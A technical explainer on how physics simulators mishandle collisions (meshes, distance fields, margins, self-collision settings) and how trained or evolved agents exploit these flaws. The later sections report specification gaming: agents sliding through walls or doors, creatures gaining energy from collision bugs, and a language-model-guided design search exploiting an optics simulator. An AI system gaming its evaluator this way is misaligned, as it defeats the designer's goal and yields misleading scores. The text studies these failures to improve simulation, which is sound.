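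Using more pieces doesn't necessarily solve the problem. V-HACD turned an M4 bolt (4 mm in diameter) into 951 pieces that looked right from a distance, but errors in the thread made contact with the nut inaccurate and unstable. For pegs, threads and gears, MuJoCo's manual now points users to mjfit, a tool that builds exact convex assemblies.

### Triangle meshes

A simulator can also test the mesh's triangles instead of a simplified shape, which leaves the cup open and the handle hollow. But many simulators test only some of the points on a mesh. For example, when neither mesh has a precomputed distance field, Newton finds the part of one mesh nearest to each vertex of the other.

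Testing only vertices is enough to detect a mesh's collision with an infinite plane, because the deepest point of a mesh is always a vertex. But this test can miss a collision between two meshes. For example, two sticks might cross in the middle, each 30 cm long and 20 mm thick, with vertices only at its corners. All 16 vertices are about 15 cm from the crossing, and none is inside the other stick. The test finds no overlap, so a robot could push one stick through the other at any speed. A finer mesh, with vertices at most 20 mm apart along the edges, would prevent this.

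A single triangle facing the wrong way could also leave a hole in an otherwise solid floor. The current version of Newton discards the contact when a convex shape is behind a triangle, so that an object that has already tunneled doesn't get stuck on the wrong side. Newton determines which side is the front from the order of the triangle's corners. If a mesh lists them in the wrong order, shapes may pass through the triangle with no contact.

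Flat triangles can also keep parts from fitting together. In a mesh, a round hole for a 4 mm peg becomes a polygon. If the polygon has 12 sides, the middle of each side lies about 0.07 mm inside the true circle. Narang and colleagues give a real clearance of 0.104 mm for such a peg, or 0.052 mm on each side, so a perfectly round peg wouldn't fit into the 12-sided hole.

Detailed meshes avoid these problems but slow the simulation down. Narang and colleagues first tried triangle meshes for the M4 bolt (47,000 triangles) and its nut (27,000). The simulation was stable only with 1 ms steps divided into ten substeps, and it ran 80 times slower than real time.

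### Signed distance fields

Narang and colleagues chose signed distance fields. The simulator computes and stores the distance from each point of a grid to the object's surface, with negative values for points inside the object. To test a point during the simulation, it looks up the surrounding grid values and interpolates between them. The sign of the result shows whether the point is inside, and the direction in which the value rises fastest gives the contact normal. A lookup takes the same time regardless of how many triangles the original mesh had.

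A signed distance field can miss thin walls. Newton's documentation recommends a field for every mesh that can collide, even a coarse one with 64 cells along its longest side. For a container 30 cm long, those cells measure 300/64 = 4.7 mm. Suppose the container has a wall 2 mm thick, parallel to the grid and midway between two layers of grid points. Each layer is 2.3 mm from the middle of the wall, and therefore 1.3 mm outside its surface. Both layers store +1.3 mm, and interpolation gives +1.3 mm everywhere between them, including inside the wall, so the simulator doesn't detect the wall.

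With a wall of thickness *w* and cells of size *c*, the chance that no layer falls inside the wall is

P(lost) = 1 − *w*/*c*, for *c* > *w*.

The chance of losing the wall here is 57%. The formula has the same form as the one for tunneling, with cell size in place of movement per step. But a lost wall is missing from every test, while tunneling depends on where the ball is at each test. A slanted wall may come out full of openings because it contains some grid points and misses others. By default, Newton adds 5 cm of padding around the mesh. If the 64 cells have to cover the padding on both sides, they grow to 6.25 mm and the chance of losing the wall rises to 68%.

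The container needs at least 150 cells along it to guarantee that a layer falls inside the wall. Newton requires a multiple of eight, so the smallest safe choice is 152. A coarser grid is reasonable for a solid object such as a brick, but it can miss the thin walls of a hollow one such as a lunchbox. A full grid with 256 cells per side has 64 times as many values as one with 64, although Newton can save memory by computing only a thin band around the surface.

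The grid can be very accurate for thick, smooth parts. The field that Narang and colleagues used for the 4 mm peg was 43 cells wide. If those cells span just the peg, each is about 0.09 mm wide, which is more than the clearance on one side, but interpolation misplaces the curved surface by only about 0.0005 mm. NVIDIA's *Newton adds contact rich manipulation and locomotion capabilities for industrial robotics* presents distance fields as a way to avoid mesh approximation in tight-fitting tasks. That description is fair for a peg, but a grid is still an approximation, and Narang and colleagues report that their method couldn't yet robustly handle some objects, including thin-walled bottles and boxes.

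A distance field describes only one of the two objects, so the simulator tests selected points on the other object against it. *Assemble Them All* (2022), which plans how to assemble products by taking them apart in simulation, tests the vertices. Narang and colleagues instead search each triangle for the point closest to the other object, which catches contacts that fall between vertices. This gives only one contact per triangle, so a large flat face made of few triangles can still sink into the other object.

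Narang and colleagues give mostly indirect evidence that their method is accurate. It simulated over 1,000 nut-and-bolt pairs in real time on one graphics processor, and a learned policy tightened the nut in 85.6% of 1,024 episodes, with forces in the range that people use. They say that agents commonly find and exploit a simulator's inaccuracies, and they take the successful training as a sign of robustness. Training is a useful stress test, but it doesn't test for inaccuracies that the policy never encountered, and they don't claim that the policy would work on a real robot.

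### Collision margins

Many simulators let users add a margin, which moves the collision surface outwards. In Newton, the margins of two shapes add up. If *s* is the true distance between the surfaces, the solver works with

*d* = *s* − (*m*_A + *m*_B)

and keeps *d* from becoming negative. Two objects with margins of 1 mm each come to rest 2 mm apart. Newton's "gap" setting, by contrast, doesn't hold objects apart.

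A margin thickens thin walls, which helps against tunneling, and it can restore contact with a wall that a coarse grid has lost. In the container example, a 2 mm margin exceeds the stored 1.3 mm, so the simulator registers a contact 2 mm in front of the real surface. But the same margin can close a hole. The 4 mm peg has 0.052 mm of room on each side, so the margins on the peg and the hole must add up to less than that. With a 1 mm margin on each part, the peg would need a hole 8 mm wide.

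Newton's default margin is zero, and margins that users set may be lost when they switch solvers. When Newton uses MuJoCo's collision detection, it sets every margin in the model to zero if the scene contains a box. It prints a warning, but any wall thickened by a margin becomes thin again.

Users can also make a hole wider than the real one. Narang and colleagues found that earlier studies of robotic assembly typically used clearances of 0.5 to 10 mm in MuJoCo and about 1 mm in PyBullet. With 1 mm of clearance, a peg can be up to 0.5 mm off-centre and still enter, about ten times the error that the real 4 mm hole allows.

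## What happens when a robot's own parts may pass through each other?

Designers of robot simulations often switch off contact between a robot's own parts. One leg can then swing through the other, or an arm through the chest, while the robot still stands on the floor and pushes objects normally.

Suppose a two-legged robot has shins 8 cm thick and earns reward for walking speed. If it sets both feet down on one line, a real shin has to swing 8 cm to the side to get past the other, but a simulated shin can pass straight through. If this makes the robot faster, training will favour it, and on a real robot the same gait would knock one leg into the other.

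### How simulators exclude pairs

The rule that skips collisions between two bodies connected by a joint covers only direct neighbours. A thigh and its shin never collide under this rule, so the knee's joint limits have to stop the shin from folding through the thigh. A thigh and the foot below it can still collide, as can the two feet. MuJoCo treats bodies fixed together without a joint as one body. It doesn't apply the rule to bodies attached directly to the world, because the floor is part of the world and a loose box, whose parent is the world, would otherwise fall through it.

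For finer control, every shape in MuJoCo has two whole numbers, contype and conaffinity. The simulator compares them bit by bit and tests a pair only if this expression is true:

(contype₁ & conaffinity₂) || (contype₂ & conaffinity₁)

The "&" keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, and "||" means "or". So the contype of one shape must share a 1 with the conaffinity of the other. Both numbers are 1 by default, so every pair passes. The following settings let two legs touch each other and the floor, but exclude contact within each leg:

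| Shape | contype | conaffinity |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1 (binary 01) | 1 (binary 01) |
| All parts of the left leg | 2 (binary 10) | 1 (binary 01) |
| All parts of the right leg | 0 (binary 00) | 3 (binary 11) |

For the two legs, 2 & 3 gives 2, which is nonzero, so the simulator tests the pair. For two parts of the left leg, 2 & 1 gives zero in both directions, so the simulator skips them. If someone changes the right leg's conaffinity from 3 to 1, the robot still stands on the floor, since 1 & 1 is 1, but its legs now pass through each other.

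MuJoCo's "exclude" element turns off collision checks between two named bodies. Its "pair" element makes the simulator check two named shapes against each other, even if the bit test or the rule about neighbours would have excluded them.

Newton uses numbered groups instead of bits. Shapes in a positive group collide with their own group and with every negative group. Shapes in a negative group collide with everything except their own group. Putting the left leg in group −1, the right leg in group −2 and the floor in group 1 has the same effect as the table. If the legs were in groups 1 and 2, they would pass through each other, because two different positive groups never collide. When a user turns off "enable_self_collisions", Newton adds every pair of shapes within the robot to its list of exclusions.

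### Why designers switch self-collision off

A robot with 30 shapes has 435 pairs of shapes. Müller, Serifi and colleagues train with 4,096 simulated robots at once, which would make about 1.8 million pairs per time step if each robot had 30 shapes. The broad phase helps less with these pairs than with others because the parts of one robot are always fairly close together. The amount of computation also depends on how a program represents the parts. *Robot Self-Collision*, a page in the documentation of the motion-planning library cuRobo, describes covering each part with 20 or more spheres and measuring the distances between the spheres of different parts, which takes at least 400 measurements for two parts.

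The same page explains that leaving these tests out causes little trouble for a single arm, because manufacturers usually choose its shape and joint limits so that it can hardly reach itself. Humanoids and robots with several arms are more likely to hit themselves.

A more urgent reason to turn off self-collision is that the simplified collision shapes near a joint may overlap even when the robot is at rest. The rule about neighbours handles some of these overlaps, but a hip may consist of three motors in a row, with a small link between each. The pelvis and the thigh are then not neighbours, and if their shapes overlap, the solver pushes them apart at every step. NVIDIA's *Robot Self-Collision Detector* warns that such forces destabilise the robot, and gives hands with many closely spaced parts as a typical case. NVIDIA's *Tutorial 4* shows a simulated Inspire Hand, a five-fingered robot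 hand, becoming unstable as soon as self-collision is turned on.

The simulator can push overlapping parts apart at high speed. *Writing an Asset Configuration*, a guide for NVIDIA's robot-learning framework Isaac Lab, contains an example that lets PhysX separate overlapping bodies at up to 100 m/s, a thousand times the cap that stopped PhysX from throwing cans out of a basket. The high limit does no harm in that example because the robot is only a cart with a pole and its self-collision is off, but it could cause harm on a hand with overlapping fingers and self-collision on.

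NVIDIA's detector lists the pairs of parts that overlap in the robot's current pose, and the user selects the pairs that the engine should ignore. Two finger segments that overlap only when the hand closes won't appear in the list while the hand is open. The list is also empty when self-collision is off for the whole robot, so an empty list doesn't prove that no parts overlap. NVIDIA says the user can instead correct the shapes or change the starting pose. Correcting the shapes is better for parts that could touch in reality, such as a fingertip and the palm, because an ignored pair stays ignored in every pose.

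Turning self-collision off entirely is quicker. In *API to check robot collision*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the owner of a wheeled robot with an arm reports losing control of the robot whenever self-collision was on. The owner left it off, which let the arm pass through the robot's body.

### Defaults in robot-learning code

MuJoCo checks for collisions between all parts of a robot except neighbouring ones, unless the model file changes this. In Isaac Lab, whether a robot's parts can collide with each other depends on the robot. Its predecessor, ORBIT, left the self-collision setting empty by default in code from 2024. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sim.schemas.schemas_cfg*, whose copyright notice runs to 2026, explains that an empty setting leaves the value in the robot's own file unchanged. Two robots can therefore behave differently under identical training code.

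Some configurations do set the self-collision switch. Another forum thread, *RL Policy Deployment on Isaac Sim fails*, includes a user's exported Isaac Lab settings for the Unitree G1, a humanoid that many laboratories use, and these settings turn self-collision off. This matters more for a G1 than for a cart with a pole because the G1's arms and legs can cross.

LeggedGym-Ex is derived from legged_gym, a widely used code base for training walking robots. Its *legged robot config* sets `self_collisions` to 0 by default, which turns self-collision on, because the number is a filter and 1 filters the contacts out. Someone who reads "self_collisions = 1" as "on" would turn self-collision off.

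A simulator may also check for collisions between only some of a robot's parts. A reply in *Shadow Hand model self collisions* explains that the model of the Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand, in Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's older training code, allows contact only between listed pairs of parts, so some parts of the hand never collide with each other.

The surest way to check whether a simulator stops a robot's parts from passing through each other is to drive one part into another and watch. In *How to enforce self-collisions with Franka?*, a user moved the target for a robot arm's hand back half a metre instead of 10 cm in Isaac Gym, and found that the simulator didn't enforce self-collisions correctly.

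### Human motions that don't fit the robot

Many humanoid policies learn by imitating recordings of people. Because a robot's proportions differ from a person's, a program must first adapt each recording to the robot's body, a step called retargeting. Most retargeting programs match the positions and directions of body parts without simulating contact. If the robot has shorter legs or thicker arms than the person, the adapted motion may put one limb inside another.

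If a reference motion includes a pose in which the robot's parts overlap, the policy can't reach that pose with self-collision on. Its score drops, and the robot's legs may push against each other until it falls. With self-collision off, the policy can copy the impossible pose exactly and earn full reward, so the error in the reference motion doesn't lower the score and can go unnoticed.

Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, measured how such errors affect training. They adapted 21 recordings to the G1 with three open programs, added a version of the same recordings from the manufacturer, and trained a separate policy for each result. For a run with stops and starts, the program ProtoMotions produced a motion in which the robot's legs intersect. A trial counted as a success only if the policy got through the whole motion:

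| Source of the running motion | Training simulator | With random variations | In MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions (legs intersect) | 20% | 40% | 26% |
| PHC | 17% | 20% | 74% |
| GMR (their own program) | 98% | 91% | 100% |
| Unitree | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Araújo and colleagues attribute the low score in MuJoCo to the intersecting legs. They report intersecting legs only for ProtoMotions, but PHC's version of the run did even worse in the training simulator, so the motion is evidently easy to get wrong in other ways too. All of these trials were in simulation.

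They traced most errors to the way the older programs scale a human body to robot size. GMR uses a separate scale factor for each body part and then fits the robot's pose in two rounds, which reduces overlap between the robot's parts but doesn't prevent it. In *ReActor*, Müller, Serifi and colleagues (2026) ran GMR on AMASS, a much larger collection of recordings, and found parts of the G1 overlapping by more than 1 cm in 7% of frames. In those frames the overlap averaged 5.6 cm.

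They also tested *OmniRetarget* (2025), a program that treats some physical requirements as hard limits. In the OmniRetarget paper's evaluation on 39 difficult motions, policies trained on its output beat those trained on older programs' output by more than 10%. On AMASS, however, it left overlaps in 12% of the G1's frames, averaging 3.3 cm deep.

*ReActor* retargets inside a physics simulation instead. A policy tries to follow the human recording using the robot's joints and motors, while the program adjusts the reference to suit the robot. The simulator pushes limbs apart whenever they touch, so the resulting motion can't contain a deep crossing. The policy can use an artificial force on the robot's trunk for poses the robot couldn't hold by itself, such as a handstand without hands, but this lowers its reward. The method left no overlaps above 1 cm on either of two humanoids. It took about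 6.5 hours on one graphics processor, while the other two programs took about 5 and 7 hours on ordinary processors.

Müller and colleagues then trained new policies to track each set of motions. On the G1, the policies completed 97.5% of motions from *ReActor*, 95.5% from *OmniRetarget* and 89.9% from GMR. Self-penetration alone can't explain this order, because *OmniRetarget*'s motions had overlaps more often than GMR's but still produced better policies. GMR's motions also had body parts below the floor in 53% of frames, while *OmniRetarget*'s never did.

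Figures like these depend on which pairs of body parts a researcher counts. *ReActor*'s measure ignores pairs within the same limb. *DexWeave* (2026), a system that trains humanoids to walk and handle objects, also uses a 1 cm threshold and leaves out pairs that overlap because of how the robot is built. For one of its datasets, it also leaves out the palms and fingers, so its measure would miss a hand that closes through itself.

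### The walker that slid on its own legs

Turning on self-collision can create a new exploit. In 2019 the YouTube programmer Code Bullet evolved two-legged creatures to walk in Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of programs that met their stated goal in an unintended way, the creatures pushed one leg into the other and used the resulting "phantom forces" to slide along the ground instead of walking.

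The forces between two legs are equal and opposite, so they can't move a creature forward without a push from the ground. The solver probably pressed or jerked a foot against the floor as it repeatedly pushed the legs apart, with friction turning this into forward motion. The leg motors could renew the overlap at every step, so the creature never ran out of thrust. Karl Sims's creatures had similarly drawn energy from a collision error in 1994.

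The evidence is a video and a one-sentence description, with no force measurements. It shows the behaviour but not whether Box2D, the time step or the strength of the motors was at fault. If the legs had been able to pass through each other, this exploit wouldn't have worked, but the walkers could then have crossed their legs unimpeded.

### Comparing the remedies

**Testing all pairs** of body parts for collisions gives the most complete protection, provided that the shapes don't overlap at rest and the solver can separate them without adding energy. It can also make a difficult skill harder to discover. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) therefore trains in two stages: the policy first finds a way to stand up with few restrictions, and trains with the robot's full collision mesh only in the second stage. Simplified collision shapes can be enough. *Embrace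 Collisions* (2025) trained a humanoid with them and with random variations in the simulation, and the policy then followed motions with extreme torso tilts on a real robot. The paper still describes the right degree of simplification as an open question.

**Testing chosen pairs** takes much less computation than testing them all. If each leg has a thigh, a shin and a foot, nine pairs cover every contact between two legs, compared with 435 pairs for a whole robot with 30 shapes. But the designer has to guess in advance where the policy will cross the robot's limbs. A list that covers only the feet would allow a gait in which the knees pass through each other. After training, the designer can replay the policy with collision testing on for all pairs to find crossings that the list missed.

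**Penalising closeness** works even for pairs of parts that the simulator doesn't check for collisions, but the penalty has to use distance, because the contact force between such a pair is always zero. A penalty proportional to max(0, 3 cm − *d*), where *d* is the distance between two parts, starts before they touch and grows as they overlap. As with penalties on overlap with other objects, a policy may still let the parts cross if the reward it gains is larger than the penalty.

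Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, note that designers often penalize self-collision in the reward, but show that this gives little guarantee that a robot will avoid it. When they gave two existing G1 policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, a motion in which the arms cross, the simulated arms overlapped in about 38% of frames, by up to 10 cm.

**Filtering the motion** is the remedy that Morton and colleagues tested, at two points: before the policy receives the reference motion, and after the policy has chosen its motor commands. They cover the robot's parts with spheres and define the gap between spheres *i* and *j* as

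*h* = ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖ − *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ

where *x* is a sphere's centre and *r* its radius. The filter makes the smallest change that keeps the gap from closing too fast, which means that the rate of change of *h* must stay above −α(*h*). If α(*h*) is 5*h* per second, for example, two arms 10 cm apart may approach at up to 50 cm/s, but at a gap of 1 cm the limit is 5 cm/s. Neither policy needed retraining. Over 100 trials for each method, at half to double the normal speed, the results were:

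| Where the filter acts | Frames with overlap (TWIST2 / SONIC) | Deepest overlap, average (TWIST2 / SONIC) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 37.6% / 37.7% | 97 mm / 100 mm |
| Reference motion | 8.5% / 7.5% | 12 mm / 53 mm |
| Motor commands | 0.35% / 1.24% | 0.5 mm / 0.4 mm |
| Both | 0.02% / 0% | 0.03 mm / 0 mm |

A clean reference motion removes most but not all of the overlap, because the policy overshoots. Filtering the motor commands catches the overshoot, but requires a good model of the robot's masses, friction and contacts with the ground. The filter also checks only one step ahead, so it can steer the robot into a pose from which it falls. When the robot had to pass under a bar, bending backwards satisfied the filter's rule as well as crouching did, but was unstable.

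The researchers didn't repeat the arm-crossing test on hardware. Instead, they had a real G1 make a related motion, a fast chop towards a table, with a rule that its hand must stay above the surface. When they filtered only the motor commands, the hand went slightly past the limit in fast movements. They blame differences between the real robot and its model, and recommend filtering both the reference motion and the motor commands.

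## How have evolved creatures gained speed or height from collision errors?

The collection by Lehman and colleagues describes two cases that are older and better documented than Code Bullet's sliding walker. In one, creatures bred for jumping flew upward when two of their own body parts touched. In the other, soft robots sank into the floor, and the force that pushed them back out also moved them along.

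Lehman and colleagues collected the anecdotes by asking for stories on their field's mailing lists. They selected 32 of the 90 submissions and made the contributors co-authors, so both accounts come first-hand from the people who ran the experiments. But the organisers were looking for "greatest hits", and neither account gives a failure rate, so the collection shows that evolution can find such errors but not how often it does.

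### Sims's jumpers

In the early 1990s the computer artist Karl Sims evolved creatures built from rectangular blocks, along with the small networks that controlled the forces at their joints. To breed jumpers, he scored each creature by the height of its lowest part above the ground.

Some of Sims's creatures scored well because of an error in the code for detecting and resolving collisions. When the corners of two body parts touched in a certain way, the simulator threw the whole creature upwards, "like impossibly-strong grasshoppers" in the words of Lehman and colleagues. After Sims patched this and other errors, the creatures evolved ways of moving that didn't break the laws of physics.

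Such an error is likely at corners, because the shortest way out of an overlap can be the wrong one near a sharp edge. But a push in the wrong direction doesn't explain the jump. As with Code Bullet's walker, forces between two parts of one body can't move the whole body by themselves. Either the lower part was resting on the ground, which took the recoil, or the simulator applied unequal forces to the two parts. The second explanation is plausible, because a bug in how the simulator conserved momentum let some of Sims's other creatures move by hitting themselves with paddle-like limbs. The published account of the jumpers is too short to decide between the two explanations.

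It also appeared only in 2018, 24 years after the experiments. The web page for *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), Sims's film about the project, provides some older evidence. It refers viewers to a reel of "bloopers" with unexpected cheating, but doesn't list which cases the reel shows.

The simulator that Sims described in 1994 already had two protections against overlap. If a step produced a new overlap above a set tolerance, the simulator went back and took a shorter step. It also tried to push apart any blocks that overlapped when a creature was created, and discarded the creature if that failed. A creature created with overlapping parts could jump once without doing any work, like a toy with a compressed spring inside. Nobody has said whether Sims added these protections because of the jumpers, but he warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy,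 even a rounding error.

Some creatures scored well in strange ways without exploiting a bug. Sims's first land creatures grew tall and fell over, which gave them a high average speed, and a real tower would also gain speed as it fell. Other cases involved bugs whose details nobody has published. In the video game NERO, evolving robots developed a wiggle that carried them up vertical walls, which Lehman and colleagues attribute to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a creature from 2015 that was supposed to cling to a ceiling and instead snapped out of bounds.

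### Cheney's vibrating robots

In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved robots made of small soft cubes, usually on a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Two kinds of cube swelled and shrank by 20% in a fixed rhythm, one expanding while the other contracted. Two more kinds were passive, one soft and one stiff. A robot's score was the distance its centre of mass travelled in ten cycles. Each experiment had 35 runs of 1,000 generations, with 30 robots per generation. That is about a million robots, so even an error that affected very few body shapes had a good chance of turning up.

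Lehman and colleagues describe what went wrong:

1. To save computation, the simulator estimated how finely it had to simulate each robot. It gave robots with many cells a short time step and robots with few cells a long one.
2. Robots evolved that had only a few cells, and therefore got a long step.
3. During one of these long steps, the lowest cells moved into the floor before the simulator detected a collision.
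4. At the next step, the simulator pushed the cells out with a strong upward force.
5. The robot landed again and the cycle repeated, so it vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

The robots were in effect setting their own time step. The simulator calculated it from the body, and the body was evolving.

This is the stronger of the two cases, since the account describes a mechanism and the changes that stopped it, and includes a sequence of images. But *Specification Gaming Examples* cites *Unshackling Evolution* as the original source, and that paper mentions neither the exploit nor the repairs. It describes a gait called "Jitter", in which a robot bounces its back end up and down to push itself forward. Jitter appeared only in runs that penalised some feature of the body, such as its number of cells. It doesn't seem to be the floor exploit, because Cheney and colleagues describe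 the robots that use it as long-bodied, and the floor exploit involved a robot of a few cells. They archived all the evolved robots and the source code, so anyone could rerun the Jitter robots with a shorter time step and see whether they still move.

There is also a discrepancy about the time step. Hiller and Lipson (2012), in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, describe the simulator that Cheney's team used, and their rule doesn't count cells. It requires

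Δ*t* < 1/(2π*ω*), with *ω* = √(*k*/*m*),

where *k* is the stiffness of a bond between two cells, *m* is the smaller of the two masses, and the bond with the highest *ω* sets the limit. For cubes with edge *l*, density *ρ* and elastic modulus *E* (a measure of a material's stiffness), *k* is *El* and *m* is *ρl*³. The longest allowed step is then *l*√(*ρ*/*E*)/2π, which depends on the size and material of the cells. Dividing the same body into smaller cells shortens the step, but removing cells lengthens it only if the stiffest bond goes with them. Cheney's team may have used an additional rule, or the 2018 account may simplify the real one.

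### Where the energy comes from

Hiller and Lipson treat the floor as a spring, as stiff as the cell that touches it. They couldn't make it much stiffer without shortening the time step for the whole simulation, and they accept that some objects sink in significantly. If the floor has stiffness *k*, pressing a cell into it to depth *d* takes an energy of

*E* = ½*kd*².

A real springy floor absorbs energy from a cell as the cell sinks in, and returns at most the same amount as it pushes the cell out. In a simulator, a cell can be above the floor at one step and at depth *d* at the next. No force acted on it in between, so it lost no energy, but the spring still pushes it out. With a floor stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a depth of 2 mm, the cell gains 2 millijoules, enough to lift a 1-gram cell by 20 cm.

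How much of this the cell keeps depends on the time step. Suppose that the 1-gram cell hits the floor at 1 m/s, the speed it reaches after falling 5.1 cm. There is no damping, the force of gravity during the contact is negligible, and the simulator updates first the velocity and then the position, as most simulators do, including Hiller and Lipson's. The rebound can vary with how far above the floor the cell was at the last step before contact:

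| Time step | Fall per step | Rebound speed | Rebound height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 ms | 0.16 mm | 1.00 m/s | 5.1 cm |
| 0.5 ms | 0.5 mm | 0.98–1.02 m/s | 4.9–5.3 cm |
| 1 ms | 1 mm | 1.00 m/s | 5.1 cm |
| 1.5 ms | 1.5 mm | 0.80–1.25 m/s | 3.3–8.0 cm |
| 2 ms | 2 mm | 0.33–3.00 m/s | 0.6–46 cm |

In the best case with a 2 ms time step, the cell starts a step just touching the floor and ends it 2 mm deep. The spring then pushes with 2 newtons, and the simulator applies that full force for the next 2 ms, although a real spring would push less as the cell rose. The cell goes from moving down at 1 m/s to moving up at 3 m/s, and its energy increases ninefold.

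Averaged over all possible starting heights, a bounce at 2 ms multiplies the energy by 3.4, so even a robot that lands at random gains energy. A robot whose rhythm makes it land at the right moment gains much more, so evolution favours that rhythm.

For this cell, Hiller and Lipson's rule limits the time step to 0.16 ms, and at that length a bounce gains practically nothing. The exploit needs a time step about ten times as long. This supports Lehman and colleagues' claim that the robots' long time steps came from a cruder rule.

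Some simulators can add energy in a collision even when the time step is short. *Evolution Gym* (Bhatia, Jackson and colleagues, 2021), a popular benchmark for evolving soft robots, computes contact forces in proportion to the overlap and holds them constant during each step, while a more accurate method computes the motion. The force therefore lags behind the overlap, so it is too weak as a cell sinks into the floor and too strong as the cell comes back out. With a step of 0.5 ms, the cell in the example would leave the floor at 1.4 to 1.5 m/s, which at least doubles its energy, whereas Hiller and Lipson's rule changes the speed by only 2%. These figures illustrate the rule without damping and don't describe an observed exploit in Evolution Gym, which runs 30 substeps for every motor command to keep the simulation stable.

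### The three repairs

According to Lehman and colleagues, Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum robot size, and adjusted how the time step was calculated so that robots sank less deeply into the floor.

Ground damping removes energy from a bounce that lasts several steps, but in the 2 ms example it would add energy. Hiller and Lipson's simulator computes damping from the cell's velocity at the start of a step. The cell is still moving down then, so the damping force points up and adds to the push from the floor. By the next step the cell has left the floor, so damping never slows its exit. Damping therefore needs a reasonably short step to work. It may also slow down robots that hop without exploiting collision errors.

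Raising the minimum robot size keeps the simulator from using its longest steps, if step length does depend on the number of cells. It also rules out small robots that move by legitimate means.

**The new step rule** deals with the cause. In the example, shortening the step from 2 ms to 0.5 ms reduces the largest possible energy gain from 800% to about 4%, but requires four times as many steps. This repair is the most likely of the three to have worked alone, though Lehman and colleagues don't say whether the team tried them separately.

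With these changes, a cell still sinks into the floor under load, but it loses roughly as much energy on the way in as it gets back on the way out.

### Cases from 2026

*EC surprising us again*, a University of Tsukuba blog post from 4 March 2026, describes a student who evolved soft robots with a standard genetic algorithm. The student sent a graph of the best score in each generation, which rose and then levelled off, as it should in a successful run. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the best robot flying away by exploiting a bug in the physics simulation.

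The post doesn't identify the bug or name the simulator. A corrective push from the floor could launch a robot like this, but so could an error unrelated to collisions. For example, some of Sims's swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts, because fast motion made errors build up in the simple method that updated their positions. The Tsukuba robot is therefore good evidence that evolution still exploits simulators, and that the exploit can be hard to see in a score curve, but it isn't evidence of a collision error.

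Two tests would narrow down the cause. If the same robot stays on the ground when the time step is halved, the energy probably comes from the length of the time step. If a deep overlap appears just before take-off, the fault is probably in how the simulator handles contacts.

Other recent examples have less to do with collisions. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that moves with its feet almost never touching the ground. The researchers had removed the rule that ended a trial when the torso dropped too low, and the robot fell over at once and slid along on its hips. Nothing in the account suggests a physics error. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), a search guided by a language model produced solar structures with tiers that floated in the air. It also exploited the optics simulator's use of discrete steps. Much like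 Cheney's team, the researchers inspected the winning designs, changed the scoring or the simulator, and ran the search again.

Some researchers check for simulator flaws before evolving controllers. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) names exploited simulator flaws as a risk of evolving robot controllers. For that study, researchers rebuilt the e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in PyBullet and verified each component before using it. Such checks can catch a wrong mass or a faulty sensor, but they would probably have missed the floor exploit, which appeared only when a very small body, a long time step and a soft floor were combined.

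## Have agents learned to pass through walls, doors and obstacles?

Trained agents have passed through walls, locked doors and pillars. In the best-documented cases, the barrier was never solid because a designer had left out its collision shape. In others, the simulator detected the contact but moved the agent unrealistically. Missed collisions may explain some older anecdotes, but those accounts include no measurements that would confirm this.

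### A door, some ramps and a ceiling

Obstacle Tower is a video game for testing learning agents, and some of its doors open only with a key. One user reported that an agent had learned to go through these doors without the key. Someone replied to ask whether this also happened in real time or only in the simulation's "fast" mode, and whether version 1.2, then the latest, had the same problem. Nobody in the exchange identified the cause.

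The question about fast mode matters because a game can run faster in two ways. It can compute the same time steps more quickly, which doesn't affect collisions, or it can use longer steps, which makes tunneling more likely. Suppose the character is 60 cm wide and the door is 10 cm thick, so they overlap for 70 cm of the character's path. At 5 m/s and 60 steps per second, the character moves about 8 cm per step, which is too little to skip the door. It could come out of the far side only if the steps were longer than 0.07 s, and skip the door entirely only if they were longer than 0.14 s. If the agent also got through in real time, a missing or wrongly disabled collision shape is the more likely cause.

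In 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the hiders learned to abuse the contact physics and remove the ramps from the play area. The seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Both descriptions suggest a faulty response to a contact, but the list doesn't describe how the ramps got past the boundary, so they may have tunneled through it. In rare cases hiders also took a box and ran away with it endlessly, which requires only an arena that agents can leave without a penalty, not a physics error.

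A genetic algorithm by Jesús Higueras produced the creature that snapped out of bounds in 2015. The creature was scored on its average height during the run, so it would score higher above the ceiling than clinging to the underside. The sudden snap is consistent with a solver pushing the body out through the far side of a thin ceiling, but the evidence is again only a video and a short description.

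In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe gathering about 60 such examples from older lists and contributors. They treat exploited simulator bugs as one class among several, and see the underlying fault as a false assumption that the designer never wrote down. For a locked door, the designer assumes that nothing can get past it without the key.

### Sliding along walls

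Researchers have compared one such exploit, in the Habitat simulator, with the behavior of a real robot. Habitat is a simulator for robots that navigate buildings. At each step the agent moves 25 cm forward, turns or stops. By default, an agent that hits a wall slides along it instead of stopping. Many game engines do the same because this makes characters easier for players to steer.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that trained agents used the sliding to take shortcuts. The usual score for such agents, success weighted by path length (SPL), is the average over all episodes of

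*S* · *ℓ* / max(*p*, *ℓ*)

where *S* is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if not, *ℓ* is the length of the shortest path, and *p* is the length of the path it took. Habitat measured *p* in straight lines from one step's position to the next. If an agent slides 15 cm along one side of a corner and 10 cm along the other within a single step, the straight line between the two positions is only 18 cm long and cuts through the wall. The agent's body stays outside the wall, so collision detection works correctly. The faults are in the response to the contact and in the way Habitat measures distance.

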